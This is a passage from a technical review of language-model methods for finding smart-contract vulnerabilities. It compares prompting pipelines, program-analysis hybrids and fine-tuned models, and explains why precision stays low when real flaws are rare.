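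Sun and colleagues' system, EvoVuln, stores general rules instead of examples, as a written procedure for each type of flaw. It doesn't rely on the model to follow the procedure unaided. For each contract, a model turns the procedure into a short program, which prompts the model with narrow yes-or-no questions and combines the answers itself. For price manipulation, for example, one question is whether the code calculates a price from a current balance, which a trader can briefly distort. Another is whether it uses an average over time, which is harder to distort. The program reports a flaw if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

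A stronger model, GPT-5.2, drafts each procedure and tests it on contracts it invents to expose gaps. It then revises the procedure after mistakes on ten real contracts, five flawed and five safe. The cheaper GPT-5-nano answers the questions during detection.

The full dataset had 159 flawed contracts of five types, taken from real attacks, and 50 safe ones. On the contracts not used for training, EvoVuln reached an average F1 of 71%, against 52% for GPT-5.2 with a zero-shot prompt. The improvement came from recall, which rose from 44% to 81%, while precision fell from 71% to 66%. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both scored 57%. One of the five types had only six flawed contracts in the test. Newer models might also narrow the gap without any rules.

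Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| GPT-5-nano with | Average F1 | F1 on reentrancy |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-shot prompt | 48% | 59% |
| The first draft of the rules, run as a program | 46% | 38% |
| The finished rules, pasted into a prompt | 49% | 74% |
| The finished rules, run as a program | 71% | 79% |

Adding good rules to the prompt improved the model's results on reentrancy but made them much worse on price manipulation, so the average hardly changed. Other class-specific prompts can have the same problem, because a model may not follow a procedure even when the prompt states it correctly.

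Developing the rules for all five types cost about $50. Checking a contract for one type then used about 850,000 input tokens (fragments of text) and cost under seven cents only because GPT-5-nano is so cheap. A new type of flaw also needs its own rules and labelled examples.

### Generating findings and then filtering them

A model's answers vary from run to run. When Chen and colleagues ran their procedure five times on each of 50 contracts, only 29 contracts got the same labels every time. Running a model more times will therefore turn up more real flaws, but also more false alarms. GPTLens, which Hu and colleagues built around their open-ended prompt, is designed to keep the additional real flaws while reducing the false alarms.

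In GPTLens, GPT-4 first acts as one or more "auditors", each of which lists up to three flaws with reasons. This step uses a fairly high temperature, the setting that controls how much the answers vary. GPT-4 then acts as a "critic" at temperature zero and scores every finding for correctness, severity and profit to an attacker. GPTLens reports the highest-scoring finding. In one case the auditor reported reentrancy because it mistook a log entry named `Transfer` for a payment, and the critic pointed out that log entries don't run outside code.

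The test used 13 contracts from the CVE register, with three trials each. A trial counted as a success only if the function, the flaw and the reasoning all matched the register.

| Setting | Successful trials (of 39) | Contracts solved at least once (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one finding | 13 | 5 |
| One auditor, three findings, random choice | 7 | 6 |
| One auditor, three findings, critic's choice | 18 | 10 |
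| Two auditors, three findings each, critic's choice | 23 | 9 |

The paper's headline result is that success rose from 38.5% to 76.9% of contracts and from 33.3% to 59.0% of trials. The first improvement was measured with one auditor and the second with two. The critic clearly did better than chance, but the test used only 13 contracts, all of them vulnerable. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

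The critic adds only one call. Its main limitation is that it can't recover a flaw the auditors never mentioned, so even a perfect critic would have solved only 10 of the 13 contracts. GPTLens also reports only one finding per contract, which discards any other real flaws.

*LLM-SmartAudit* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the auditor and critic with a team in which the model plays a project manager, a counsellor, an auditor and a Solidity expert. They work in pairs, with one setting the task and the other carrying it out. Each pair then swaps roles to re-examine the finding, and must agree within three rounds. In the broad mode, the team looks for anything wrong, while in the targeted mode it works through 40 scenarios, each with advice and examples for one type of flaw.

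The first test had ten flawed contracts for each of ten classes, plus ten safe contracts. Adding up the results for all classes gives 100 flawed and 100 safe cases:

| Model | Single zero-shot prompt | Team, broad mode | Team, targeted mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66 found, 11 false alarms | 74 found, 5 false alarms | 94 found, 5 false alarms |
| GPT-4o | 84 found, 8 false alarms | 88 found, 1 false alarm | 98 found, 1 false alarm |

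Both models are obsolete, but the pattern is still informative. Discussion mostly removed false alarms, while the targeted scenarios found more flaws. With GPT-4o, 11 of the 14 extra flaws were in two classes, transaction order and gas limits. Wei and colleagues didn't test the 40 scenarios as ordinary prompts without the team, so the role-playing may have contributed little to the gain in targeted mode.

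They also ran the system on 102 projects from Code4rena contests, which had 1,408 known flaws of medium or high severity. The broad mode found 14% of these flaws and the targeted mode found 48%. They did not report false alarms for this test, which is a serious omission because the system uses 40 questions per contract, and each one can produce a false alarm. They reported a cost of up to $1 per contract, and the projects contained 6,454 contracts.

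Several of the same researchers later let the model choose what to check for. In *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model summarises the contract with help from Slither and draws up a list of checks. After each check, a second prompt asks the model to justify its finding from the code and look for existing defences. This prompt can include passages from sources such as the SWC Registry. The system keeps only findings above a set confidence level. It makes two model calls per check, plus about three for the whole contract. If the plan omits a risk, the system never checks for it. The paper reports 100% accuracy on common benchmarks, which mostly shows that those benchmarks have become too easy.

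Good results on small tests have not always carried over to real projects. Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran three earlier LLM-based tools on 80 real protocols in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*. Each tool either found almost nothing or had a false-positive rate above 97%. The team had an interest in the comparison because the paper presents a competing system, Heimdallr. Heimdallr also generates findings and then filters them, rejecting attacks that depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as a stolen administrator's key.

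### Adding program analysis

A critic that runs on the same model as the auditor may make the same mistakes. Conventional program analysis is a more independent check. GPTScan, which Sun, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system that used it this way. Experts describe scenarios in which a flaw can arise, and the model answers yes or no to whether a function fits one. GPTScan reports a possible flaw only if static analysis confirms it.

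As a result, GPTScan raises few false alarms but misses many flaws. In the original test, it found 40 of 232 flaws in 72 projects, according to Wei and colleagues. When Sun and colleagues ran it again in 2026, 94% of its price-manipulation reports were correct, but it caught only 36% of such cases and none of the access-control flaws. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5-nano left its average recall at 10%, which suggests that the fixed scenarios limit GPTScan more than the model does.

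*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids handwritten scenarios by learning from contracts already in use. It is based on the idea that a contract deserves a closer look if it lacks a check that most contracts make before the same action. The main example is Euler Finance, a lending platform that lost about $197 million in March 2023. One of its functions let borrowers give away collateral without checking that the rest still covered their debt. A comparable withdrawal function in another lending contract makes that check.

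To build its library, LogicScan takes 43,749 long-lived and busy contracts from Ethereum. A small model describes what each public function does and lists its checks in a simple formal notation. LogicScan then uses program analysis to test this output. A parser tests the notation, and a second program compares the number of checks listed with the number in the source code. If the counts differ, the model gets up to four attempts to correct the list.

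To examine a new function, LogicScan retrieves up to five functions with similar descriptions from the same kind of contract. It keeps the checks that most of them share and asks a larger model whether the new function makes them too. It also shows the model any other code that changes the same variables, since a check that seems to be missing may be there. LogicScan treats the model's verdict as final, unlike GPTScan, so a mistaken verdict can still end up in the results.

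Gao and colleagues compared LogicScan with GPT-5.2 on its own, using two sets of business-logic flaws:

| Test set | Flawed functions | Found by LogicScan | Found by GPT-5.2 alone | F1, LogicScan and GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts from real attacks | 70 | 66 | 43 | 85.2% and 28.2% |
| Web3Bugs | 134 | 111 | 52 | 73.7% and 26.1% |

The difference is large, and most of the gap in F1 comes from fewer false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours LogicScan, because the team selected the attacked contracts for the type of flaw that LogicScan targets. The published counts for GPT-5.2 on Web3Bugs add up to 116 flaws instead of 134, which makes its reported recall slightly too high.

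Checking code with LogicScan costs about eight cents per thousand lines, not counting the work of building the library. Its main limitation is that it relies on precedent. There may be no comparable contracts for a new kind of product, and a safe but unusual design can look like a mistake. LogicScan also examines one function call at a time, so it misses flaws like the one in Balancer v2, a trading platform, where an attacker stole funds by accumulating tiny rounding errors over many operations.

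## How is a model trained on labelled contracts?

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. It adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model largely reproduces the labels on a set of training contracts. The tuned model does a narrower job than a general one, but it can be small enough to run on a developer's own computer.

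### From code to labels

Software first splits the code into tokens. The line `balances[msg.sender] = 0;` might become `balances`, `[`, `msg`, `.`, `sender` and so on. The model turns the tokens into a list of numbers that represents the code as a whole. A final layer, added for this task, converts the list into one score per vulnerability class, and the sigmoid function maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. In multi-label classification the scores don't have to add up to 1, so a contract can score 0.9 for reentrancy and 0.8 for access control.

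At first these scores are meaningless, because the final layer starts with random values. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the classes. For each class, p is the score, and y is 1 if the label includes the class and 0 if it doesn't. For `withdraw()`, y is 1 for reentrancy, so a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. After each batch of contracts, the training software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It normally stops when the loss on a separate set of validation contracts no longer falls.

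Someone still has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a finding. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 contracts have a reentrancy flaw and 10 have some rare flaw. A model might produce these invented results:

| Threshold | Reentrancy: found, false alarms | F1 | Rare flaw: found, false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 of 200, 30 | 0.82 | 3 of 10, 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 180 of 200, 90 | 0.77 | 7 of 10, 14 | 0.45 |
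| 0.1 | 195 of 200, 300 | 0.56 | 9 of 10, 90 | 0.17 |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the model finds four more of the ten rare flaws but raises 12 more false alarms. For reentrancy, the same change adds 60 false alarms and lowers F1. The best threshold therefore differs between classes. Rare classes often need a lower one, because a model that has seen few examples of a flaw tends to give it low scores. Researchers should choose thresholds on the validation contracts, since choosing them on the test contracts would inflate the results.

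### One model in two sizes

*BreachT5* (2025), a master's thesis by Nguyen, fine-tunes two versions of CodeT5+, an open model for code, with 220 million and 770 million parameters. CodeT5+'s original training data contained no Solidity. The dataset listed each contract once per label, and merging the duplicates reduced 111,897 entries to 67,474 contracts. Nguyen used 48,000 of them for training, 12,000 for validation and the rest for testing. The labels cover 11 SWC classes plus "non-vulnerable". They come from an automated tool with manual checks, and Nguyen acknowledges that some are wrong.

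CodeT5+ accepts only about 500 tokens at a time, so Nguyen split longer contracts into overlapping windows and gave each contract the highest score from any window. This can separate a line from the code that makes it safe. For example, the compiler version is at the top of the file, while a subtraction may be several windows down. Nguyen blames this for the smaller model's false alarms on integer overflow. Its precision was 44% for overflow and 72% for reentrancy, at almost the same recall. The explanation is reasonable, but Nguyen didn't test it.

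Rare classes were the other difficulty. The dataset has 17,698 examples of reentrancy and only 959 of unprotected withdrawals. With a weighted version of the ordinary loss, the model sometimes stopped reporting certain rare classes altogether, so Nguyen switched to focal loss:

loss = −Σ w (1 − q)^1.5 log q

Here q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which is p if the class is present and 1 − p if it is absent. The middle factor shrinks the loss more on easy cases, to 3% of its normal size at q = 0.9 compared with 59% at q = 0.3. The weight w is 1.45 for reentrancy and 10.64 for unprotected withdrawals. As the formula stands, w applies equally to contracts with and without the flaw, so it gives a rare class more influence on training but doesn't penalize a missed flaw more than a false alarm.

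| F1 | 220 million | 770 million | BreachT5 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 0.591 | 0.612 | 0.615 |
| Macro average | 0.511 | 0.496 | 0.556 |
| Reentrancy | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.827 |
| Loops that exceed the gas limit | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.998 |
| Failed calls that block a contract | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.277 |
| Unprotected withdrawals | 0.806 | 0.739 | 0.942 |

The larger model did better on the five most common labels but worse on six of the seven rarest, although one of those six was nearly a tie. Nguyen attributes this to the larger model reinforcing common patterns and smoothing over rare signals. Stopping training based on the overall validation loss, which mostly reflects the common classes, may have contributed.

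Another possible cause is that both models used a single threshold for all labels. If the larger model generally gives rare classes lower scores, it will miss them at that threshold even if it ranks the flawed contracts above the safe ones. Nguyen doesn't report either model's test results with a separate threshold for each class, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

BreachT5 averages the two models' scores, giving more weight in each class to the model that did better in validation, and then applies a separate threshold to each class. This raised macro F1 to 0.556. Micro F1 barely changed, and the 0.612 in the thesis's abstract is the score of the larger model alone. Some of the improvement probably comes from the thresholds rather than the averaging. On the gas-limit class, the smaller model alone had 99.6% recall and 76% precision, so a higher threshold might have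 removed many of the false alarms without a second model.

Nguyen also compared BreachT5 with GPT-5 on 1,000 contracts. BreachT5 had a macro F1 of 0.559, and GPT-5 had 0.143. GPT-5's F1 on the "non-vulnerable" label was only 0.024, which means it correctly labelled at most about 12 of the 401 safe contracts. Nguyen's claim that GPT-5 often defaulted to that label therefore can't be right.

The comparison also favoured BreachT5, which had learned the dataset's labelling conventions from 48,000 contracts, whereas GPT-5 got a list of SWC codes and no examples. Some of those codes are misleading. For example, Nguyen mapped the dataset's "external bug" class to SWC-120, the code for weak randomness, so a model that followed the official definition could lose points.

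### Learning from explanations

A bare label doesn't indicate which part of the code justifies it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained Smart-LLaMA, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on both labels and explanations. They first had it predict the next token in 186,397 unlabelled contracts to familiarise it with Solidity, mixing in general text so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities. They then trained it on the labelled examples and their explanations. The loss was the average of the label loss and the explanation loss.

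The researchers then repeated the training with parts left out. The table gives F1 for each class. "Timestamp" means a contract relies on a block's recorded time, which block producers can shift slightly, and "delegatecall" means a contract unsafely runs another contract's code on its own storage.

| Training | Reentrancy | Timestamp | Overflow | Delegatecall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 88% | 96% | 86% | 89% |
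| Without the unlabelled contracts | 69% | 87% | 57% | 68% |
| Without the explanations | 6% | 49% | 45% | 35% |

The large benefit measured from training with explanations is probably exaggerated, because the model trained without them seems not to have learned the task properly. Its accuracy on reentrancy was 71%, about the share of safe contracts in the test, so it must have answered "safe" almost every time. Other models trained on labels alone, including both of Nguyen's, do much better.

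Four security experts rated 881 of Smart-LLaMA's explanations on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Share with the top mark | Untuned Llama | Smart-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 33% | 69% |
| Completeness | 22% | 57% |
| Conciseness | 17% | 66% |

Llama-3.1-70B gave 89% of Smart-LLaMA's explanations the top mark for correctness, 20 percentage points more than the experts did.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Smart-LLaMA-DPO*, added a third stage called direct preference optimisation. The model receives 1,442 pairs of explanations, each with a preferred and a rejected version, and the following loss:

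loss = −log σ(β(a − b))

Here a is the change in the log-probability of the preferred explanation since the start of this stage, and b is the same change for the rejected one. The constant β scales the difference between a and b, and the sigmoid σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred explanation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the experts wrote the rejected explanations to be broadly correct but shallow, this stage mainly teaches the model to be thorough and does less to teach it to be accurate.

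The new version reached an F1 of 85% to 96% on the same four classes and 83% on a group of logic flaws that usually need a human expert. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the test set changed. Removing the preference stage lowered F1 on reentrancy from 88% to 73%. Removing both this stage and the unlabelled contracts gave 80%, better than removing either alone, so it is hard to say how much each stage contributes.

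Five experts rated 95% of the new explanations as clear or fairly clear, but only 81% as correct or fairly correct. At least 13% were therefore easy to follow but substantially wrong.

### Separating the verdict from the reason

*Combining Fine-Tuning and LLM-based Agents for Intuitive Smart Contract Auditing with Justifications* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents iAudit, which instead uses one model for the verdict and another for the explanation. Both are copies of CodeLlama-13b tuned with LoRA, a method that saves computing power by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones.

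The first model, the Detector, learns to write that the label is "safe" or "vulnerable", without using a scoring layer. It answers five differently worded prompts, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. The Reasoner takes this verdict as given and writes ten explanations, half of them with information about which functions call each other. Two untuned copies of another model, Mixtral, serve as the Ranker and the Critic. The Ranker picks the best explanation or merges several, and the Critic accepts the result or sends it back, for up to five rounds.

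The training and test data consist of 1,734 vulnerable functions, taken from 263 audit reports, and 1,810 safe functions. The team selected the safe functions by using GPT-based matching to find ones that didn't resemble any known flaw, so the "safe" label is a model's judgement. GPT-3.5 also expanded the auditors' explanations, many of which were short.

iAudit reached an F1 of 91.21%, with 93% precision and 89% recall. The abstract describes the test set as 263 real vulnerabilities, but 263 is the number of audit reports. The test actually used 709 functions, about 366 of them vulnerable. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 labelled every one of the 709 as vulnerable, which gave them an F1 of 68%. GraphCodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 88% after tuning on the same data, so most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from the training data and not from iAudit's design.

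A Detector trained on a single prompt wording had an F1 of 83%. Training on five wordings raised the score to between 90% and 91% with any one of them, and taking a majority vote across all five added almost nothing.

Ma and colleagues also tried training one model to produce both the label and the explanation, and it did worse than two separate models. They suspect that the long explanation dominates the loss, so the model learns too little about the one-word label. Adding examples with only a label raised the combined model's F1 to 84%, which supports this. The combined model's weaker performance seems to contradict Smart-LLaMA, where explanations improved detection. The loss may explain the difference, because Smart-LLaMA's formula treats the label as a separate part with equal weight. However, nobody has compared the two methods on the same data while changing only the loss.

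iAudit's explanations were far less reliable than its verdicts. Only 38% matched the cause that the auditors had given, compared with 24% for GPT-4's explanations. GPT-4 also judged the matches, so both figures are approximate. Taken at face value, they mean that in at least half of the cases iAudit gave the right verdict with a reason that didn't match the auditors'. The Ranker and Critic can do little about this if none of the Reasoner's ten explanations is right.

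### Letting several tuned models vote

Different models make different mistakes, so a vote among them might cancel some out. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, tested this with five open models of roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. They tuned each on 775 labelled contracts and then on 28 from the CVE register. Each model lists up to five flaws and the functions that contain them. They used two voting schemes, one that gives better models more weight and one that counts all votes equally and breaks ties in favour of the model ranked higher in a preset order.

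The test used 108 contracts, each with one known flaw. A contract counted as solved if the flaw and its function were among the five answers:

| Method | Contracts solved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, untuned | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, tuned | 56% |
| Five tuned models, weighted vote | 56% |
| Five tuned models, vote with tie-breaking | 60% |

Almost all of the improvement came from tuning. Voting improved the result by about four contracts at best, and it required running five models instead of one. When the models could give only one answer, the best result was 40%.

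Even these figures may be too high. Yuan and colleagues report using 25% of the CVE contracts for tuning and 80% for testing, which totals more than 100%, so some contracts may have been used for both. The test had no safe contracts, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Most of the flaws the model found were integer overflows, which Solidity now prevents by default. It had great difficulty detecting access control flaws.

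### From a balanced test to real code

The Detector in iAudit wrongly flagged about 24 (7%) of the 343 safe functions in its test. In a real project, where most functions are safe, the same rate could easily produce more false alarms than true findings.

The safe examples in a balanced set may also be too easy to recognise. In *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits*, Putra, Saputra and colleagues (2026) report 98.25% accuracy for a small tuned model, or 280 right answers out of 285. Their flawed snippets come from audit reports, and their safe ones from 500 large projects in active use. They matched the number of functions in the two groups so the model couldn't rely on length, but the sources may still differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues' vulnerable functions had a median of 49.5 lines, and their safe ones 35.5. They attribute some of iAudit's false alarms to complex code.

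Pairs of flawed and repaired code make a harder test. Huang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned five models on ordinary software in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026). The models scored well when the safe code was unrelated to the flawed code, but often flagged repaired code as vulnerable. Training on written reasoning reduced these false alarms, but the models then missed more flaws. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) reports that models classified both versions correctly in 39.5% of pairs, and in 19% when the code came from unfamiliar projects.

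Results can also get much worse on another team's contracts. *Examining the Effectiveness of Transformer-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Scan* (2026) describes an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that could no longer recognise safe contracts when moved to a newer dataset, possibly because the contracts were longer. In the tests for Smart-LLaMA-DPO, iAudit's F1 fell from 91% to between 43% and 76%, depending on the class, even after Yu and colleagues had retrained it on their own data. That is a large drop, although Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and most of the classes were not the logic flaws iAudit was designed to find.

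### When is a small tuned model still worthwhile?

*FTSmartAudit* (2024) argued that small models trained on good data could match or beat large commercial ones at this task. General models have improved greatly since then, and the comparisons haven't kept up. iAudit was compared with GPT-4, Smart-LLaMA-DPO with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and BreachT5 with GPT-5 using a bare prompt. None of these results shows that a small tuned model is more accurate than a late-2026 general model with good instructions and tools.

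Written instructions are also easier to move to a new model. Sun and colleagues transferred EvoVuln's detection rules unchanged from GPT-5-nano to two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5, with only a modest loss of performance. A team that has tuned a model has to repeat the training to benefit from a better one, and again as Solidity and the common flaws change.

Putra and colleagues use models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters because ordinary graphics cards often have only 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory. A model of that size can check every change while a developer is working, without sending unreleased code to an outside company. If the model has a scoring layer, the team can set the alarm threshold to suit the number of alarms it has time to review. Training such a model suits a company that writes many similar token contracts and has plenty of reliable labels for a few familiar flaws.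 It is much less useful to an auditor examining a new kind of lending platform, where the most expensive mistake may not belong to any class in the training data.

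## How often are the labels right, and why are so many alarms false?

In 2023, David and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the code behind 52 attacks on decentralised finance, the lending and trading services that run on smart contracts. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 found 32 of the 73 flaws and raised 740 false alarms, or about 23 for every flaw it found. Claude 1.3 did about as badly. It found 36% of the flaws, and 4% of its alarms were correct. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, but false alarms remain common, partly because real flaws are rare.

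### The 2023 experiment, repeated in 2026

Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance with their nine-class prompt. Average recall rose from 51% with GPT-3.5 to 84% with GPT-4o and 88% with GPT-4, but precision stayed between 20% and 23%.

Iuliano and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 test in October 2026, using the same June 2023 version of the model, two prompts, 142 contracts and temperature of 0.7. They ran everything five times. Macro-averaged recall was 0.90, compared with 0.88 in the original test, and precision was 0.24, compared with 0.23. Each run produced roughly 130 correct labels and 370 false alarms, so GPT-4 reported about three and a half flaws per contract, of which about one was right.

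The averages hide large differences between classes:

| Class | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Bad randomness | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Denial of service | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Front-running | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Reentrancy | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Short addresses | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
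| Time manipulation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Unchecked calls | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 did best on bad randomness, where a contract draws random numbers from values that others can predict or influence. Iuliano and colleagues suggest that this flaw leaves clearer traces in the code. But GPT-4 raised many false alarms for denial of service, where someone can make a contract unusable. The published rates imply that about six contracts had this flaw. GPT-4 flagged all of them in every run, along with about 84 contracts that didn't have it.

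Some rows are based on very few contracts. The short-address class has only one, so a recall of 0.80 means GPT-4 found the flaw in four runs out of five. Front-running has about four, which helps explain why its recall was 0.70 in the original study and 0.50 in the repeat. Some of the alarms counted as false may be correct, because every contract in the set has at least one flaw and the labels may omit others.

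Iuliano and colleagues then gave the same prompts to four open models with different internal designs:

| Model | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3 (12 billion) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| RWKV-7 (about 14 billion) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
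| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Qwen-3.5 came closest to GPT-4 and beat it on unchecked calls, with a precision of 0.67. Gemma-3 flagged almost everything, reporting denial of service in 91% of the contracts without that label. Its average recall would be 0.93 if the short-address contract, which it missed in all five runs, were excluded.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raised far fewer alarms than the other models and missed about 70% of the flaws. The alarms they did raise were no more likely to be correct.

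Iuliano and colleagues wanted to learn whether a model's design explains its behaviour, but the evidence that it does is weak. Qwen-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite share a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token, yet they behaved very differently. RWKV-7 keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier text, which the researchers think makes it lose track of code from earlier in the contract. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's design when it released the model, so grouping it with Gemma-3 is an assumption.

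The team also did not check for each model whether the second prompt correctly turned the free-text answer into zeros and ones. Some of the missing findings could have been lost in that step. Two other models, Bamba and Jamba 2, got stuck repeating themselves and produced nothing to score.

All of these models are old or small. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because the prompt already included "think step by step". So although the repeat confirms the 2023 result, it can't show how often a leading model of late 2026 is right.

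Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, a more recent reasoning model, by itself on their two sets of business-logic flaws. It produced 95 correct reports and 423 false ones, a precision of 18%. That is a lot of false alarms for a model far stronger than GPT-4, although these flaws are harder to recognise than most of the nine older classes, and contest labels don't cover every flaw in a project.

### Asking about one class at a time

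Xiao and colleagues measured false alarms directly in January 2025. They gave five models 997 files from TOP200, their set of well-audited projects, and asked whether each contract was vulnerable to any attack. On average, the models labeled 66% of the files vulnerable, and only Yi-large labeled fewer than half that way.

The team suspected that the question was too vague. In a second test, on contracts from Web3Bugs, they asked about one named class at a time, such as access control. The table pools their published counts for six classes:

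| Model | False-positive rate, any flaw | False-positive rate, one class | Recall, one class | Precision, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 14% | 38% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 29% | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 49% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-plus | 52% | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| Yi-large | 45% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that asking a narrower question lowers the false-positive rate. The rate was lower for every model, but the improvement is smaller than it looks.

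Most of the models now missed many flaws. Yi-large found only one of 79, so its low false-positive rate mostly reflects that it hardly ever answered "yes". Some models replied that they couldn't evaluate the contract, and the team counted these replies as "no". Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model that kept high recall, still raised a false alarm on about half the questions.

Second, the 85% false-alarm rate is per contract, while the 14% rate is per question, and a developer who wants full coverage has to ask all six questions. If GPT-4o-mini's errors on the six classes were independent, about 58% of safe contracts would still get at least one false alarm. That is better than 85% but much worse than 14%. The two tests also used different contracts, so the wording of the question can't account for all of the improvement.

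David and colleagues also asked about one type of flaw at a time in 2023, and they still got 740 false alarms.

### Flagging a contract without naming its flaw

Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026) tested 11 models on Android apps, smart contracts and software for connected devices in *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, a larger comparison involving the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Only Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 were tested on the smart contracts, because running all 11 models on such a large set would have cost too much. The other nine were tested only on 100 Android samples, so the study is much less informative about smart contracts than its size suggests.

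The contracts came from IR-Fuzz, a hand-checked collection of real Ethereum code with eight types of flaw:

| | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Files flagged as vulnerable | 4,147 of 4,285 (96.8%) | 4,260 of 4,285 (99.4%) |
| Files with the right flaw named | 2,385 (55.7%) | 3,667 (85.6%) |

Kouliaridis and colleagues call the first row high performance, but they give no false-positive rate, and a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 100%. Other models readily flag safe contracts, so the first row is weak evidence of an ability to tell vulnerable contracts from safe ones.

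The second row is more useful. Qwen 2.5 flagged about 1,760 files without naming the right flaw. A developer who received those reports would know something was wrong but would look for it in the wrong place. Even this row may overstate the models' accuracy, since they could name several flaws per file and the study doesn't count the wrong ones.

### What happens when few contracts are flawed

All of these test sets contain more flaws than a developer would normally meet. Suppose a share *s* of contracts has a certain flaw, and a model has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. Then:

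precision = *s r* / (*s r* + (1 − *s*) *f*)

In the repeat of Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.57 on reentrancy, so its false positive rate, *f*, was 0.43. If 100 of 10,000 contracts had a reentrancy flaw, GPT-4 would flag 97 of those 100 and 4,257 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 97 of the 4,354 alarms, about 2%, would be real.

| Share of contracts with the flaw | Share of alarms that are real |
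|---|---|
| 22% (roughly the share in the test) | 39% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

The figure of one flaw in 100 is illustrative, not measured, and error rates from old teaching examples may not carry over to new code. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. With one flaw in 100, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 43% to about 1% for half of the alarms to be real.

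The same calculation works with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a contract is flawed by *r*/*f*, which is about 2.3 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 2.3 to 99. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of real alarms to only about 5%, even if its mistakes were completely independent of the first check's, which is unlikely for two runs of the same model. For bad randomness, where GPT-4 rarely raised false alarms, the multiplier is about 14, and a single alarm would be right 12% of the time.

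A negative answer is more useful than a positive one. GPT-4 would pass 5,646 of the 10,000 contracts, and only three of those would be reentrant. A contract that passes therefore has about a 0.05% chance of being reentrant, down from 1%. A model like this could serve as a first filter for reentrancy, but someone would still have to review more than 4,000 alarms, and the filter would not detect other classes of flaw.

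### Why the alarms are false

Chen and colleagues classified 375 false alarms from GPT-4 by hand, and Gao and colleagues did the same for 75 from LogicScan, their system for finding checks that similar contracts have but a new one lacks.

| Cause | GPT-4 | LogicScan |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what a variable or function does | 191 | – |
| Expected a guard that the contract didn't need | 124 | – |
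| Flagged code that can never run | 45 | – |
| Read a comment as code | 11 | – |
| Unusual but harmless design | – | 38 |
| The check was in a calling function | – | 13 |
| The language itself prevents the problem | – | 7 |
| Other | 4 | 17 |

The categories don't match and the two systems look for different things, so the columns can't be added up, but they do suggest several common causes.

A model can raise a false alarm because it misses a protection elsewhere in the code. LogicScan, for example, flagged a transfer function for not rejecting an empty address, although the function that called it had already checked for one. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 also overlooked obvious protections, such as `require` statements and modifiers, especially in long inputs.

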